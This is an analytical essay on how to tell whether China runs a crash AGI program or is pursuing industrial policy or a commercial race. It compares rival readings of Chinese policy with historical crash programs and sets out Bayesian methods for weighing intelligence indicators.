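# Telling a crash AGI program apart from ordinary industrial policy and commercial competition

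## Why the same facts support opposite conclusions

A crash program is a state effort that puts one technical goal ahead of cost and other state aims to reach it sooner. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States secretly built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Since at least 2024, analysts and officials in Washington have argued over whether China has such a program for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A more ordinary explanation is industrial policy, where a state supports a sector to build it up and spread its products through the economy. Another is a commercial race, where firms compete for capability, customers and capital for their own reasons. All of these would produce chip purchases, new data centres and ambitious official plans, so people who agree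 on nearly every fact about Chinese AI can still disagree about which explanation is right.

### The AI+ Opinions

In August 2025, China's executive branch, the State Council (2025), issued its Opinions on the "AI+" initiative, which illustrate the problem well. Despite their name, the Opinions are instructions. The State Council addressed them to every province and ministry and told the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, to coordinate the work. Most of the text is about using AI, in fields ranging from crop breeding and elder care to public tendering.

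The dated targets are also about use. The "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, when the "intelligent economy" should also be a major source of growth. The 2035 milestone, which has no number, is that China will have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society.

In a shorter part on supply, the State Council backs basic AI theory, new model architectures, AI chips, very large computing clusters, open-source software and long-term investment funds. The term AGI appears nowhere, and no clause sets a level of ability for a Chinese model to reach by a given year.

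Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that the Opinions nonetheless make AGI a national goal. His evidence begins with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which listed general AI models and theory as a research subject. In 2018, Xi Jinping asked the Politburo for breakthroughs at the frontier. Beijing's city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020 and adopted measures to promote the field in 2023. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a program that divided AGI into subfields. By then the Chinese firm DeepSeek had released its R1 model, which Johnson says made the goal look attainable. He concludes that by tying AI agents and large models to the milestones of 2027, 2030 and 2035, the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national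 modernization benchmark".

Johnson expects the objection that all this is adoption policy. He answers that frontier research and adoption form a single strategy, in which adoption brings growth and political legitimacy and research brings control over the core technology.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, reads the same Opinions in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) as a plan for applications and adoption, with no direct reference to AGI. He notes that official Chinese timelines concern the spread of AI, not an explosive takeoff. He sees a precedent in the "Internet+" initiative of 2015, which pushed an earlier general-purpose technology into industry and public services. (AI was then only the eleventh sub-item under Internet+, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.) In testimony to a House committee in April, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*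 (2026), he said more bluntly that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He supports this with three tests of China's conduct, concerning chip imports, control of data centres and the open release of models.

The two men share a good deal of other evidence too, and they split over it in the same way.

| Evidence both cite | Johnson's reading | Chan's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase on general AI theory in the 2017 plan | A core research target | One mention, in passing |
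| Xi's Politburo session on AI, April 2025 | Tacit endorsement of AGI as attainable | A speech about a strategic technology that omits AGI |
| Beijing's municipal measures of 2023 | The first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable | Ordinary support for compute, data and models |
| Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu's 2025 speech on AGI and superintelligence | A sign that the party-state thinks AGI attainable and necessary | A sign that companies have an ambition their government lacks |

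Part of the disagreement is over terminology. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* explains that the Chinese term in these documents can mean AGI, "general AI" or "general-purpose AI" depending on context. But the AI+ Opinions do not contain the term, so Johnson adds it himself. For example, he writes that the State Council wants "AI-native" firms with operating logics rooted in *general* intelligence, whereas in the published translation their operating logic is simply based on AI. His thesis is also hard to test because he claims that adoption and frontier research are inseparable. If spreading AI through hospitals and factories counts as pursuing AGI, it is hard to think of an AI policy that would count as evidence against it.

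Chan's reading also has a gap. The plan's silence about AGI is informative only if a government that wanted AGI would have said so in this document, and a plan for getting farms and factories to use AI is not the obvious place to announce it. The supply clauses also matter, because a ministry that cared only about uptake could leave new model architectures to somebody else.

The Opinions probably didn't change either man's mind. Chan was lead author, with Smith and colleagues, of *Full Stack*, a June 2025 RAND report that already argued Chinese policymakers were not focused on winning a race to AGI. Johnson's argument was already seven years old when the State Council first published anything on AI+. He also doesn't quite describe a crash program. He calls AGI a top-priority project, but says that its pursuit is no "quixotic moonshot" and belongs to a wider plan for the economy. Johnson could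 be right about the goal even if China has no crash program to reach it.

### What analysts can see and what they must infer

Much of the observable evidence concerns compute, the computing capacity (mainly specialised chips) that developers use to train and run AI models. Outsiders can estimate it from chip sales and company spending. In his testimony, Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion across three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft then planned to spend in 2026 alone. The gap is evidence against a Chinese sprint to AGI, but weaker evidence than its size suggests, because American export controls limit which chips Chinese firms can buy, whatever their government wants. Chan also describes China's drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency as "Manhattan Project-like", so the state may well be running something close to a crash program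 in chips without running one in AGI.

Many leading Chinese models have open weights, which means the developer publishes the parameters, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Developers of most top American models sell access instead. Giving a model away would be odd for a secret weapons project, but it makes sense for a company that is short of money and chips and wants users around the world.

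Intentions are harder to establish because analysts cannot observe them directly. An intelligence estimate is a judgment, made from incomplete evidence, about what another state can do or means to do, and analysts use words such as "probably" to show how sure they are. For instance, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judges in its March Annual Threat Assessment that Chinese officials "probably fear" that a planned American missile shield will make Washington more willing to use force in a crisis. Analysts infer that fear from what officials say and do, and they would have to infer a decision to sprint for AGI in the same way.

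Analysts discipline such inferences with indicators, which are observable events or conditions that they list in advance because they take them to bear on a hypothesis. Listing them in advance matters because once Xi has given a speech, a capable analyst can fit it into almost any account of Chinese policy, as the table above suggests. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* shows the same difficulty in a dialogue where a "believer" and a "skeptic" cite articles from the same party newspaper against each other. An analyst who had written down beforehand what Xi would say if AGI were the goal, and what he would say if it weren't, would be less free to reinterpret the speech afterward.

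### The Commission's proposal and its critics

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, based a policy proposal on one reading of Chinese intentions. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the secretary of defense to make the effort a national priority. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

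Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a critique published the same day, looked for the evidence behind that sentence. The Commission's report ran to 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but it mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommend an American race, and offered nothing on a Chinese one. Obsolete also reviewed the 2017 plan, which aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, and thought its industry target of one trillion yuan looked like normal industrial growth. The Commission's definition of AGI was also a problem, because the same sentence required systems "as good as or better than" humans and systems that would beat the sharpest human minds at every task.

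This criticism weakens the report more than it weakens the claim that China is rushing to build AGI. Obsolete says explicitly that it is not denying the claim, only arguing that solid evidence for it would presumably have made it into the report. The exchange also predates DeepSeek's R1 and the AI+ Opinions, so it can't settle what China has done since. In September 2025, The Wire China again found no race. It reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that the top leaders had yet to make it a national target.

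### The cost of each mistake

An analyst can go wrong here by seeing a crash program that does not exist or by missing one that does.

The usual example of a false alarm is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American defence officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. According to Obsolete, the claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up, until new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. A false alarm over AGI could also bring about the foreign programs it warned of. In a comment that Obsolete reprinted, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that an American sprint would show other countries that AGI was feasible and give them an urgent reason to start sprints of their own.

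Michael Kuiken, another member of the Commission, made the case for fearing a missed crash program. He said at a hearing that if China got to AGI first, the United States would find itself at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". On this view, a country that fails to detect a rival's crash program loses the time in which a response could still work.

A small piece of arithmetic shows how these costs bear on policy. Let *p* be the probability that a crash program exists, *M* the cost of failing to respond to a real one, and *F* the cost of responding to an imaginary one. If a response would fully avert the loss, it is worth making when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is to say when

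*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, a government should act once it thinks a program is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, it should act at any probability above 10%. Kuiken could therefore believe that a Chinese crash program was rather unlikely and still want to race, because his argument is about the size of *M*, while Helberg's claim was about *p*. Confusing the two can easily lead to a bad estimate, since a frightening *M* tends to make thin evidence for *p* feel sufficient. Gwern's point complicates the calculation, because if a mistaken response sets off a real race, *F* includes some of the danger that the response was supposed to prevent.

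People also dispute how large *M* is. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a tolerable cost. Some Chinese technologists think that coming second is survivable. Chan quotes Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, as saying that Chinese teams quickly replicate a technical approach once others have shown that it works. A government that believed this would have less reason to fund a crash program.

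### The public record in Washington

CNAS published its report in August 2026, with the AI+ Opinions and a year of argument about them to draw on, but it still did not settle on one reading. It examined China through four interpretive lenses and judged that the truth was probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of them, with AGI rising on Beijing's list of priorities but not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. Its recommendations to American policymakers include developing a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and running an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building it. Any decision to intervene should rest on good tracking of those inputs.

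American intelligence agencies have said little publicly. The AI section of the Intelligence Community's 2026 assessment calls China the most capable competitor to the United States and says China aims to displace the U.S. as global AI leader by 2030. The 2025 edition gave the same aim and date, according to BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. The 2026 section adds that China is driving adoption at scale but doesn't mention AGI, so Chan and Johnson could both agree with it. The agencies may have a classified estimate that goes further.

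The U.S. Congress has ordered the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The order is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act that became law in December 2025. Among other duties, the committee must assess "any pursuit or development" of AGI by adversaries of the United States. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and the department must publish the unclassified part.

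The intelligence agencies have no comparable public assignment. The intelligence provisions of the same act (U.S. Congress, 2025) include four sections on AI, which cover matters such as security guidance and a ban on DeepSeek's products on the agencies' systems. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes eleven more in a bill that the committee sent to the Senate in August. The closest of these to such an assignment is a requirement to analyse the risks of an AI technology export before the Commerce Department licenses it. For Taiwan, the bill would create a task force to provide "indications and warning" of Chinese military aggression, but it contains no such arrangement for AGI.

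The Pentagon's committee will also have to decide what counts as AGI, because Congress did not define it in Section 1535. DefenseScoop's article on the bill, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), borrowed a definition from IBM.

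## What would count as a crash AGI program

Defining AGI would solve only part of the Pentagon committee's problem. The committee's assignment covers any pursuit of AGI, including work by a university laboratory with a small grant and by several companies that sell chatbots. A crash program is much narrower, and a useful definition of one must exclude some real and ambitious state projects.

### Five features to look for

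The basic idea of a crash program, one goal put ahead of cost and other aims, breaks down into five features that an outsider could in principle check:

1. The state has one technical goal, stated at least to the people doing the work, and specific enough that they could agree on whether they had reached it. "Lead the world in AI" is too vague. "A model that can do a research engineer's job without help" would do.
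2. The goal has a deadline, which can be a date or a rival to beat.
3. Somebody has the authority to override ministries and firms, for example by taking chips from one company and giving them to another.
4. The program pays for several approaches at once and accepts that much of the money will go to waste, because trying them one after another would take too long.
5. The state visibly gives up something else that it wants.

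The first two are easy to meet, because a government can announce a goal and a date and then forget about both. The rest require it to spend money or lose goodwill. The fifth matters most, because a state that has never had to give anything up hasn't shown what its priorities are.

A sacrifice also has to be a choice to count as evidence of a crash program. Chinese chip factories make their most advanced chips on older machines, which Chan (2026) says severely reduces the share of usable chips and drives up the cost of each one. They use these machines because export controls stop them from buying better ones, so the waste is not proof of China's priorities.

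Secrecy is a poor test of a crash program, though many people would add it and enormous size to the list because the Manhattan Project had both. Secrecy describes what outsiders can see. Companies routinely hide ordinary research from competitors, and a state may want the whole world to watch its crash program.

Total spending is a poor test of whether a crash AGI program exists. The skeptic in ChinaTalk's dialogue points out that Beijing's earlier "AI megaproject" spent only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. By Chan's figures, the four big American cloud companies plan to spend more than two thousand times that amount in 2026, but they are competing with one another and no government ordered the spending.

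### Four test cases

A rival can count in place of a target date because of the Manhattan Project. The scientists who pressed for an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first, and in March 1942 Franklin Roosevelt told his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, that time was of the essence. Yet for months the project's priority rating was too low to get scarce materials quickly. General Leslie Groves took over in September 1942 and within days persuaded the War Production Board to let him assign the top rating. The Army then built plants for three different ways of enriching uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent the project more than 14,000 tons of silver for electromagnets. By the five features, the bomb project had been running for some time before it became a crash program.

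NASA ran Apollo in public. In May 1961, John F. Kennedy told Congress that the goal was to land a man on the Moon and return him safely before the decade was out. The following April, the government gave Apollo its highest priority rating, which put its orders ahead of other customers' at the factory. In a White House meeting that Kennedy recorded in November 1962, James Webb, the head of NASA, wanted to treat the landing as one of several top priorities, alongside space science. Kennedy told him that it was the top priority and that, apart from beating the Soviet Union, he was not that interested in space. Apollo is a weaker fit on parallel approaches, because NASA compared the main routes to the Moon largely on paper and built only the one it chose in 1962. It would be odd to disqualify Apollo for this, given how clear the other four features are.

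Japan's Fifth Generation computer project was industrial policy, although its ambitions and timetable could make it look like a crash AI program. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 with a ten-year plan for machines that would reason over stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The project alarmed foreigners much as Chinese AI does now, and the American and British governments started their own computing programs partly in response. The ministry could not command the computer industry. It borrowed researchers from electronics firms, which kept building conventional machines. It also committed to a single approach, logic programming on parallel hardware, and spent roughly $400 million over the decade without giving up much elsewhere.

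China's lithography effort is the closest current case. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a prototype in Shenzhen that generates extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers need to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes such machines commercially, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. The government aims to produce working chips on the prototype by 2028, although people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of Xi, runs the wider semiconductor strategy from a Communist Party commission, and Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers.

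Two people familiar with the recruitment drive told Reuters that some recruits with foreign nationality had received Chinese passports and kept their other nationality, although China officially prohibits dual citizenship. This is the best evidence of sacrifice, because it puts hiring engineers ahead of upholding nationality law. The evidence for parallel approaches is thinner. One state institute integrated the light into the prototype's optical system, while a team at another filed eight patents on light sources in 18 months, which could mean competing approaches or a division of labour.

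Reuters' account relies entirely on a handful of unnamed people, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to its questions. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) and Chan's testimony both take the story from Reuters, so they do not confirm it independently. If the account is right, the project meets the criteria for goal, deadline, authority and sacrifice.

The whole Chinese chip effort is a less clear case than the one machine, because a complete supply chain is hardly a single technical goal. The effort began as industrial policy. China founded its two largest chip foundries in the 1990s and in 2000, and in 2014 it set out to lead every major segment of the industry by 2030. The effort has since become urgent. Chan argues that American controls under the first Trump administration and then under Biden greatly accelerated it, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls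 for "extraordinary measures" to overcome those controls.

### Five rival hypotheses

"Does China have a crash program?" is too crude a question because the answer may differ for chips and for AGI. Five hypotheses cover the main possibilities, and they differ in what they predict about goals, control and sacrifice.

| Hypothesis | Goals | Control | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A state crash program for AGI | A level of AI ability, by a date or before a rival | A central authority assigns chips, staff and research tasks across firms | Adoption, profits and chip self-reliance give way to faster progress on models |
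| 2. Industrial policy for adoption and self-reliance | Uptake, output and domestic supply | Ministries and provinces set targets and pay subsidies, while firms choose their own research | Frontier research gives way when it competes with growth, jobs or stability |
| 3. A commercial race among firms that themselves want AGI | Founders name AGI, whether or not the state does | Founders and investors decide | Firms give up revenue for research, and the state gives up little |
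| 4. A crash program for chips, not AGI | A domestic machine or manufacturing process by a set date | A central authority directs chipmakers and their suppliers, and mostly leaves AI developers alone | AI developers put up with worse chips so that domestic suppliers get orders |
| 5. Hedging | AGI as a research subject, with no date for reaching it | The state builds capacity that it could take over later, and for now leaves it alone | Modest spending on capacity that adoption alone would not need |

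Even analysts who think that Beijing wants AGI seldom defend the first hypothesis in full. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a typical example from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how one city's practice of exposing AI to real-world problems supports "China's march to general AI". This claim is about China's goal and doesn't show that China is rushing to reach it. A covert military program would involve the same control and sacrifices, but outsiders would not see them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who found little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort in 2025, acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector, according to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*.

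Electricity is a useful comparison for the second hypothesis. American Affairs suggests that the most influential Chinese view of AI, in practice and in policy, treats it as a general-purpose technology like electricity. A country benefits from electricity by wiring up factories and homes, not by reaching a particular voltage first. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment similarly told the journalist Derek Thompson, in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), that Xi sees AI as something that will help a huge number of industries. Sheehan also said that AI is "far and away" the technology that China's leaders care about most, so their strong interest doesn't by itself favour the first hypothesis over the second.

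The third hypothesis is that firms drive the race and that they want AGI. The evidence is better for the first part. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, describes how differently the companies make money. ByteDance keeps its Doubao chatbot closed and competes for domestic users, MiniMax earns roughly 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and Alibaba gives its Qwen models away to attract cloud customers. A central planner would be unlikely to design such a mix of business models.

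Whether the firms want AGI is more contentious. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese AI companies as "playing a different game" from their American rivals. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who admits to being an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese firms are more set on AGI than most people believe. Thompson also cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears devoted to building it. But Liang was talking to investors, whom a founder would want to excite, so his remarks are weaker evidence than private remarks usually are. A company can also have both commercial and AGI motives. Zhipu gets over 60% of its revenue from deploying AI for businesses, according to The Cipher Brief, and it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.

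The lithography project strongly supports the fourth hypothesis, but the chip market is harder to interpret. Chan reports that domestic products made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. A crash program for chips would produce a rise like that, but so would ordinary support for self-reliance or a shortage of American chips.

Hedging is the easiest hypothesis to misuse, because almost anything can look like preparation for a decision nobody has made. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that Xi has pushed for a self-sufficient AI ecosystem. That would help a later sprint for AGI, but also nearly everything else a government might do with AI. The hedging hypothesis is useful only if it predicts spending that adoption wouldn't justify, such as a large training cluster the state keeps in reserve.

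One recent sign fits hedging better than it fits pure adoption policy. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that the new Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. If so, it is no longer plausible that the Chinese term in this document just means "general-purpose AI". The first and fifth hypotheses both remain possible, because the separate listing sets a goal without any visible authority or sacrifice attached.

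### Can a state pursue adoption and AGI together?

A government can fit more than one of the hypotheses in the table. It can spread AI through its hospitals and fund AGI research in the same budget. CSET makes this point in response to two American commentators, Eric Schmidt and Jack Shanahan, who had praised China for applying AI across society while the United States fixated on AGI. CSET agrees that China is ahead on adoption but says that China "has by no means de-emphasized" AGI. Its definition of AGI is more demanding than usual, requiring AI to exceed human cognitive skills in all domains. Johnson goes further and treats adoption and the pursuit of AGI as a single strategy.

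Robots make the objection harder to answer. American Affairs describes a Chinese school of thought, "embodied AI", whose supporters tend to doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI and prefer to build systems that learn from the physical world through robots and self-driving cars. If they are right, or if Beijing merely believes them, putting a robot in a car factory is both adoption and AGI research. Chan reports that embodied AI is a major priority in the Five-Year Plan and a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. An analyst couldn't tell from the amount spent whether the state was trying to improve its factories or develop AGI.

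Separating aims from priorities resolves this difficulty. Aims can coexist for years, and a priority becomes visible only when two aims conflict and someone has to choose between them. Webb and Kennedy both wanted a Moon landing, and Kennedy did not object to space science as such. Their disagreement became clear when they had to rank the two.

China's shortage of chips forces such choices fairly often. A cluster can serve millions of chatbot users or train a larger model, but not both at full capacity. Commercial and AGI goals can conflict even in embodied AI. A factory manager wants a robot that repeats one task reliably, whereas a researcher looking for general intelligence would want it to attempt unfamiliar tasks, even if it fails at many of them. Chan notes that local governments have helped to set up laboratories where human operators generate training data for robots. These laboratories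 are slightly better evidence of an AGI program than robot sales are, because they put learning ahead of immediate output, although a government that only wanted useful factory robots might also fund them.

Each hypothesis then becomes a claim about what happens when goals conflict. Under the first, the state prioritizes AGI. Under the second, it prioritizes growth, jobs, stability or self-reliance. Under the third, it leaves the decision to firms. Under the fourth, it prioritizes domestic chips, even at the expense of better models. A hedging state funds enough AGI work to keep the option open but won't let it displace anything important. Several of these can be true of different parts of one country. DeepSeek may be chasing AGI for its own reasons while a Party commission runs a crash program in lithography, and neither would show that the state puts AGI first.

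This answer depends on scarcity, because a government with enough money and chips for everything might never reveal how it ranks its goals. Beijing could also put chips first now because it wants AGI later. By the definition above, that would be hedging until Beijing put AGI itself ahead of something else. The lithography project's stated purpose gives little support to this theory. One of Reuters' sources said the aim was to get the United States "100% kicked out" of China's supply chains, which is a reason to want chips whether or not AGI is possible.

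Johnson's view that adoption and AGI belong to a single strategy is a claim about aims. Calling that strategy a crash program requires the further claim that AGI takes priority when the two stop reinforcing each other.

### The four lenses in the CNAS report

Jacob Stokes combined four lenses in his CNAS report instead of choosing one. Lenses can be combined because each may describe something true about a large country. The five hypotheses are harder to combine, since two different aims can't both prevail when they conflict. The lenses are probably better for describing Chinese AI as a whole, and the hypotheses for testing whether a particular description is false.

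CNAS also asks a different question, "whether and to what degree" China is pursuing AGI, as opposed to promoting useful but less capable systems. That contrast separates the second hypothesis from the other two, but it doesn't separate the first from the third, because a state and a startup can both pursue AGI. It also doesn't address chips. A government could be pursuing AGI to a considerable degree, in CNAS's sense, without overriding any ministry.

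CNAS's verdict that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities is about the state, and it can still be roughly translated into these terms. In a crash program, AGI would be at the top of that list and another priority would be visibly lowered in favor of it. If AGI rises without displacing anything, that looks more like hedging, or like industrial policy made by officials who have started to take AGI seriously.

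The other half of the verdict, the contrast with Silicon Valley, is about China's AI community, so it bears mainly on the third hypothesis. Chorzempa's view of the firms conflicts with that contrast. But even if he is right about the companies and CNAS is wrong, that would not make the state's effort a crash program.

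## How to measure what a sign is worth

The five hypotheses predict many of the same events. A chip subsidy, for example, is worth little as a sign until an analyst knows how much more often crash programs produce subsidies than ordinary policy does.

Intelligence analysts call this property diagnosticity. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer defined it as how much an item of evidence helps an analyst judge the relative likelihood of alternative hypotheses. In his example, a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is sick, but it does little to show which illness the patient has because so many illnesses cause a fever.

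A large state fund for AI is strong evidence that the government cares about AI but poor evidence about why. Heuer saw the same problem in the lists of signs that military analysts use to warn of an attack, because many of those signs would also appear if the other side were bluffing to apply diplomatic pressure.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem from the eighteenth century, puts a number on diagnosticity. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 5% means 5 chances for and 95 against, or odds of 1 to 19. The rule is

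posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are the odds before the analyst sees the sign and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the sign if there is a crash program, divided by its probability if there isn't one.

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates about China. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% probability that a country has a crash AGI program, and the country then publishes an ambitious national AI plan. The analyst thinks a country with a crash program would publish such a plan 95% of the time, and a country without one would do so 85% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, so the probability rises from 5% to 5.6%. Five independent signs of this strength would multiply the odds by about 1.74 and raise the probability from 5% to only about 8%.

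Suppose instead that the analyst sees a ministry take chips from one AI company and give them to another. The analyst thinks this would happen, and become known, in 40% of crash programs and in 2% of other cases. The ratio is 20, so odds of 1 to 19 become 20 to 19, and the probability rises from 5% to about 51%. The same rise would take 27 independent signs of the weaker kind. If the analyst looks for such a transfer and doesn't find one, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.98, and the probability falls from 5% to about 3%.

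The transfer of chips is worth far more as a sign of a crash program than the national plan, because it hardly ever happens without one. An analyst who asked only how likely a crash program is to produce each sign would rank them the wrong way round, since the likelihood is 95% for the plan and 40% for the transfer.

The CIA experimented with this method between 1967 and the mid-1970s, mostly on questions of war, and its analysts constantly met signs like the national plan. In *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, Nicholas Schweitzer works through one such sign, a remark by Israel's finance minister that his country's economy was in a state of war and scarcity. An analyst might put the probability of such a remark at 99% if Israel were planning a major offensive against Syria within 30 days, and at 80% if it were not. If the analyst had thought an offensive 10% likely beforehand, the remark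 would raise that to only 12%.

### Estimating the probability people forget

People tend to neglect how likely a sign would be if their favoured hypothesis were false. Heuer describes an experiment in which the psychologist P. C. Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind the sequence by proposing other sequences. Someone who suspected "ascending even numbers" would typically try more ascending even numbers and hear that each one fitted. The actual rule was any three ascending numbers. Only six of the 29 participants were right the first time they thought they had found the rule, because hardly anyone tested sequences that their theory ruled out.

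The best check on a sign is to count how often it appeared in cases where there was no crash program. CIA photo interpreters did something like this to identify military units. According to Schweitzer, they might put the chance of seeing a group of ten tanks at 90% in a motorised rifle battalion and 10% in an infantry unit. These figures began as expert guesses, which the interpreters later supplemented by studying units whose identity they already knew.

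An analyst can compare a suspected crash AGI program with known cases from other sectors, other countries and earlier plans. If China's plans for other strategic industries routinely set dated targets and create investment funds, then those features are likely under ordinary industrial policy. American technology companies are competing without a government order, so they are the natural place to check how often firms build enormous data centres for their own reasons. Japan's Fifth Generation project shows that a ministry can announce a ten-year plan for thinking machines without a crash program behind it. Comparing AI+ with the 2015 Internet+ initiative helps separate what is new about AI+ from how the State Council usually writes.

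If 17 of 20 ordinary plans contain a feature, the probability of seeing it without a crash program is about 0.85. Rare signs are harder to handle, because finding none in 20 cases doesn't show that the probability is zero. Schweitzer warned against entering a zero, since a hypothesis whose probability reaches zero can't recover, whatever evidence arrives later. A common correction adds one to the number of times the sign appeared and two to the number of cases, which gives 1/22, or about 0.045. The ratio for the transfer of chips would then be about 9 instead of 20, and the posterior would be 32% instead of 51%. An analyst would need 48 ordinary cases without such a transfer to reach the 0.02 in the example. Analysts therefore need much more background research to claim that a sign is nearly conclusive than to claim that it is weak.

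The comparison cases also have to be similar enough to AI. Almost any AI plan would look extraordinary next to a plan for fisheries. Other industries that the same government has called strategic are a fairer comparison, though they still may not match AI in cost or prestige.

A count can also mislead an analyst who stops thinking about what produced it. Jack Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* recounts that by the start of 1962, agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. Such reports plainly appeared whether or not there were missiles, so analysts had good reason to discount the next one. But later that year the Soviet Union did ship missiles to Cuba. Analysts would have needed to count more specific reports separately, such as those describing an object too long to be an air-defence missile.

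An analyst has to estimate the probability of seeing a sign during a crash program mainly by reasoning, because there have been too few such programs to calculate a frequency. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are two examples, but an analyst could easily mistake a peculiarity of one for a feature of all crash programs.

### When there are more than two hypotheses

"No crash program" covers four possibilities, and a sign may be common under one and rare under another. Suppose a country's largest computing clusters spend most of their time training frontier models instead of serving users. An analyst would expect that in a commercial race but not under an ordinary adoption policy.

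With more than two hypotheses, the analyst multiplies each prior by the probability of the sign under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of the products. The figures here are again invented.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the sign | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash program for AGI | 5% | 0.80 | 9.5% |
| Industrial policy | 50% | 0.20 | 23.8% |
| Commercial race | 30% | 0.80 | 57.1% |
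| Crash program for chips | 10% | 0.20 | 4.8% |
| Hedging | 5% | 0.40 | 4.8% |

The sign is equally likely under a crash AGI program and a commercial race, and four times as likely under either as under industrial policy. Because the commercial race started with a much higher prior, it ends up as the leading explanation, and the probability of a crash program rises only to about 10%. An analyst who considered only a crash program and industrial policy would think they had found good evidence of a crash program.

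An indicator list that does well on one question can be nearly useless on a closely related one. *A Study in Indications Methodology*, an American Cold War experiment by Diane Ramsey and Boerner, took seven hypotheses about hostile action by the Soviet Union and its allies, from a surprise attack on the United States to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Five experienced judges rated how strongly each of 28 indicators counted for or against each hypothesis. When Ramsey and Boerner compared the average ratings for eight of the indicators, limited war and guerrilla warfare had nearly the same pattern, so an analyst who saw those eight signs would have struggled to tell them apart. The same eight indicators separated general war from limited war quite well.

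### Signs with a common cause

An analyst can multiply likelihood ratios only if, once a hypothesis is assumed, seeing one sign doesn't make the others more or less likely. Signs about AI policy often fail this condition. The AI+ Opinions went to every province, so provinces were likely to issue AI plans regardless of Beijing's ultimate aim. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments. An analyst who treated a plan from each as an independent sign with a ratio of about 1.12 would raise the probability of a crash program from 5% to 62% because of a single decision in Beijing.

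The likelihood ratio for a later sign should take the earlier sign as given. Once the State Council has issued instructions, a provincial plan is almost certain under every hypothesis, so its ratio is close to 1 and it adds almost no evidence. A province diverting money from hospitals to a training cluster would be stronger evidence, because the instructions don't make that likely.

Zlotnick's 1970 paper *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how this affects warnings of war. Suppose a large country has been threatening a small neighbour and then moves troops toward the border. The threats have already led the analyst to expect either an invasion or very strong pressure just short of one. A country would move troops in either case, so the ratio is about 1 and the movement hardly changes the odds, even though it seems at first to be good evidence of an invasion. It would look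 like an obvious warning only later, to people who knew that the invasion had happened.

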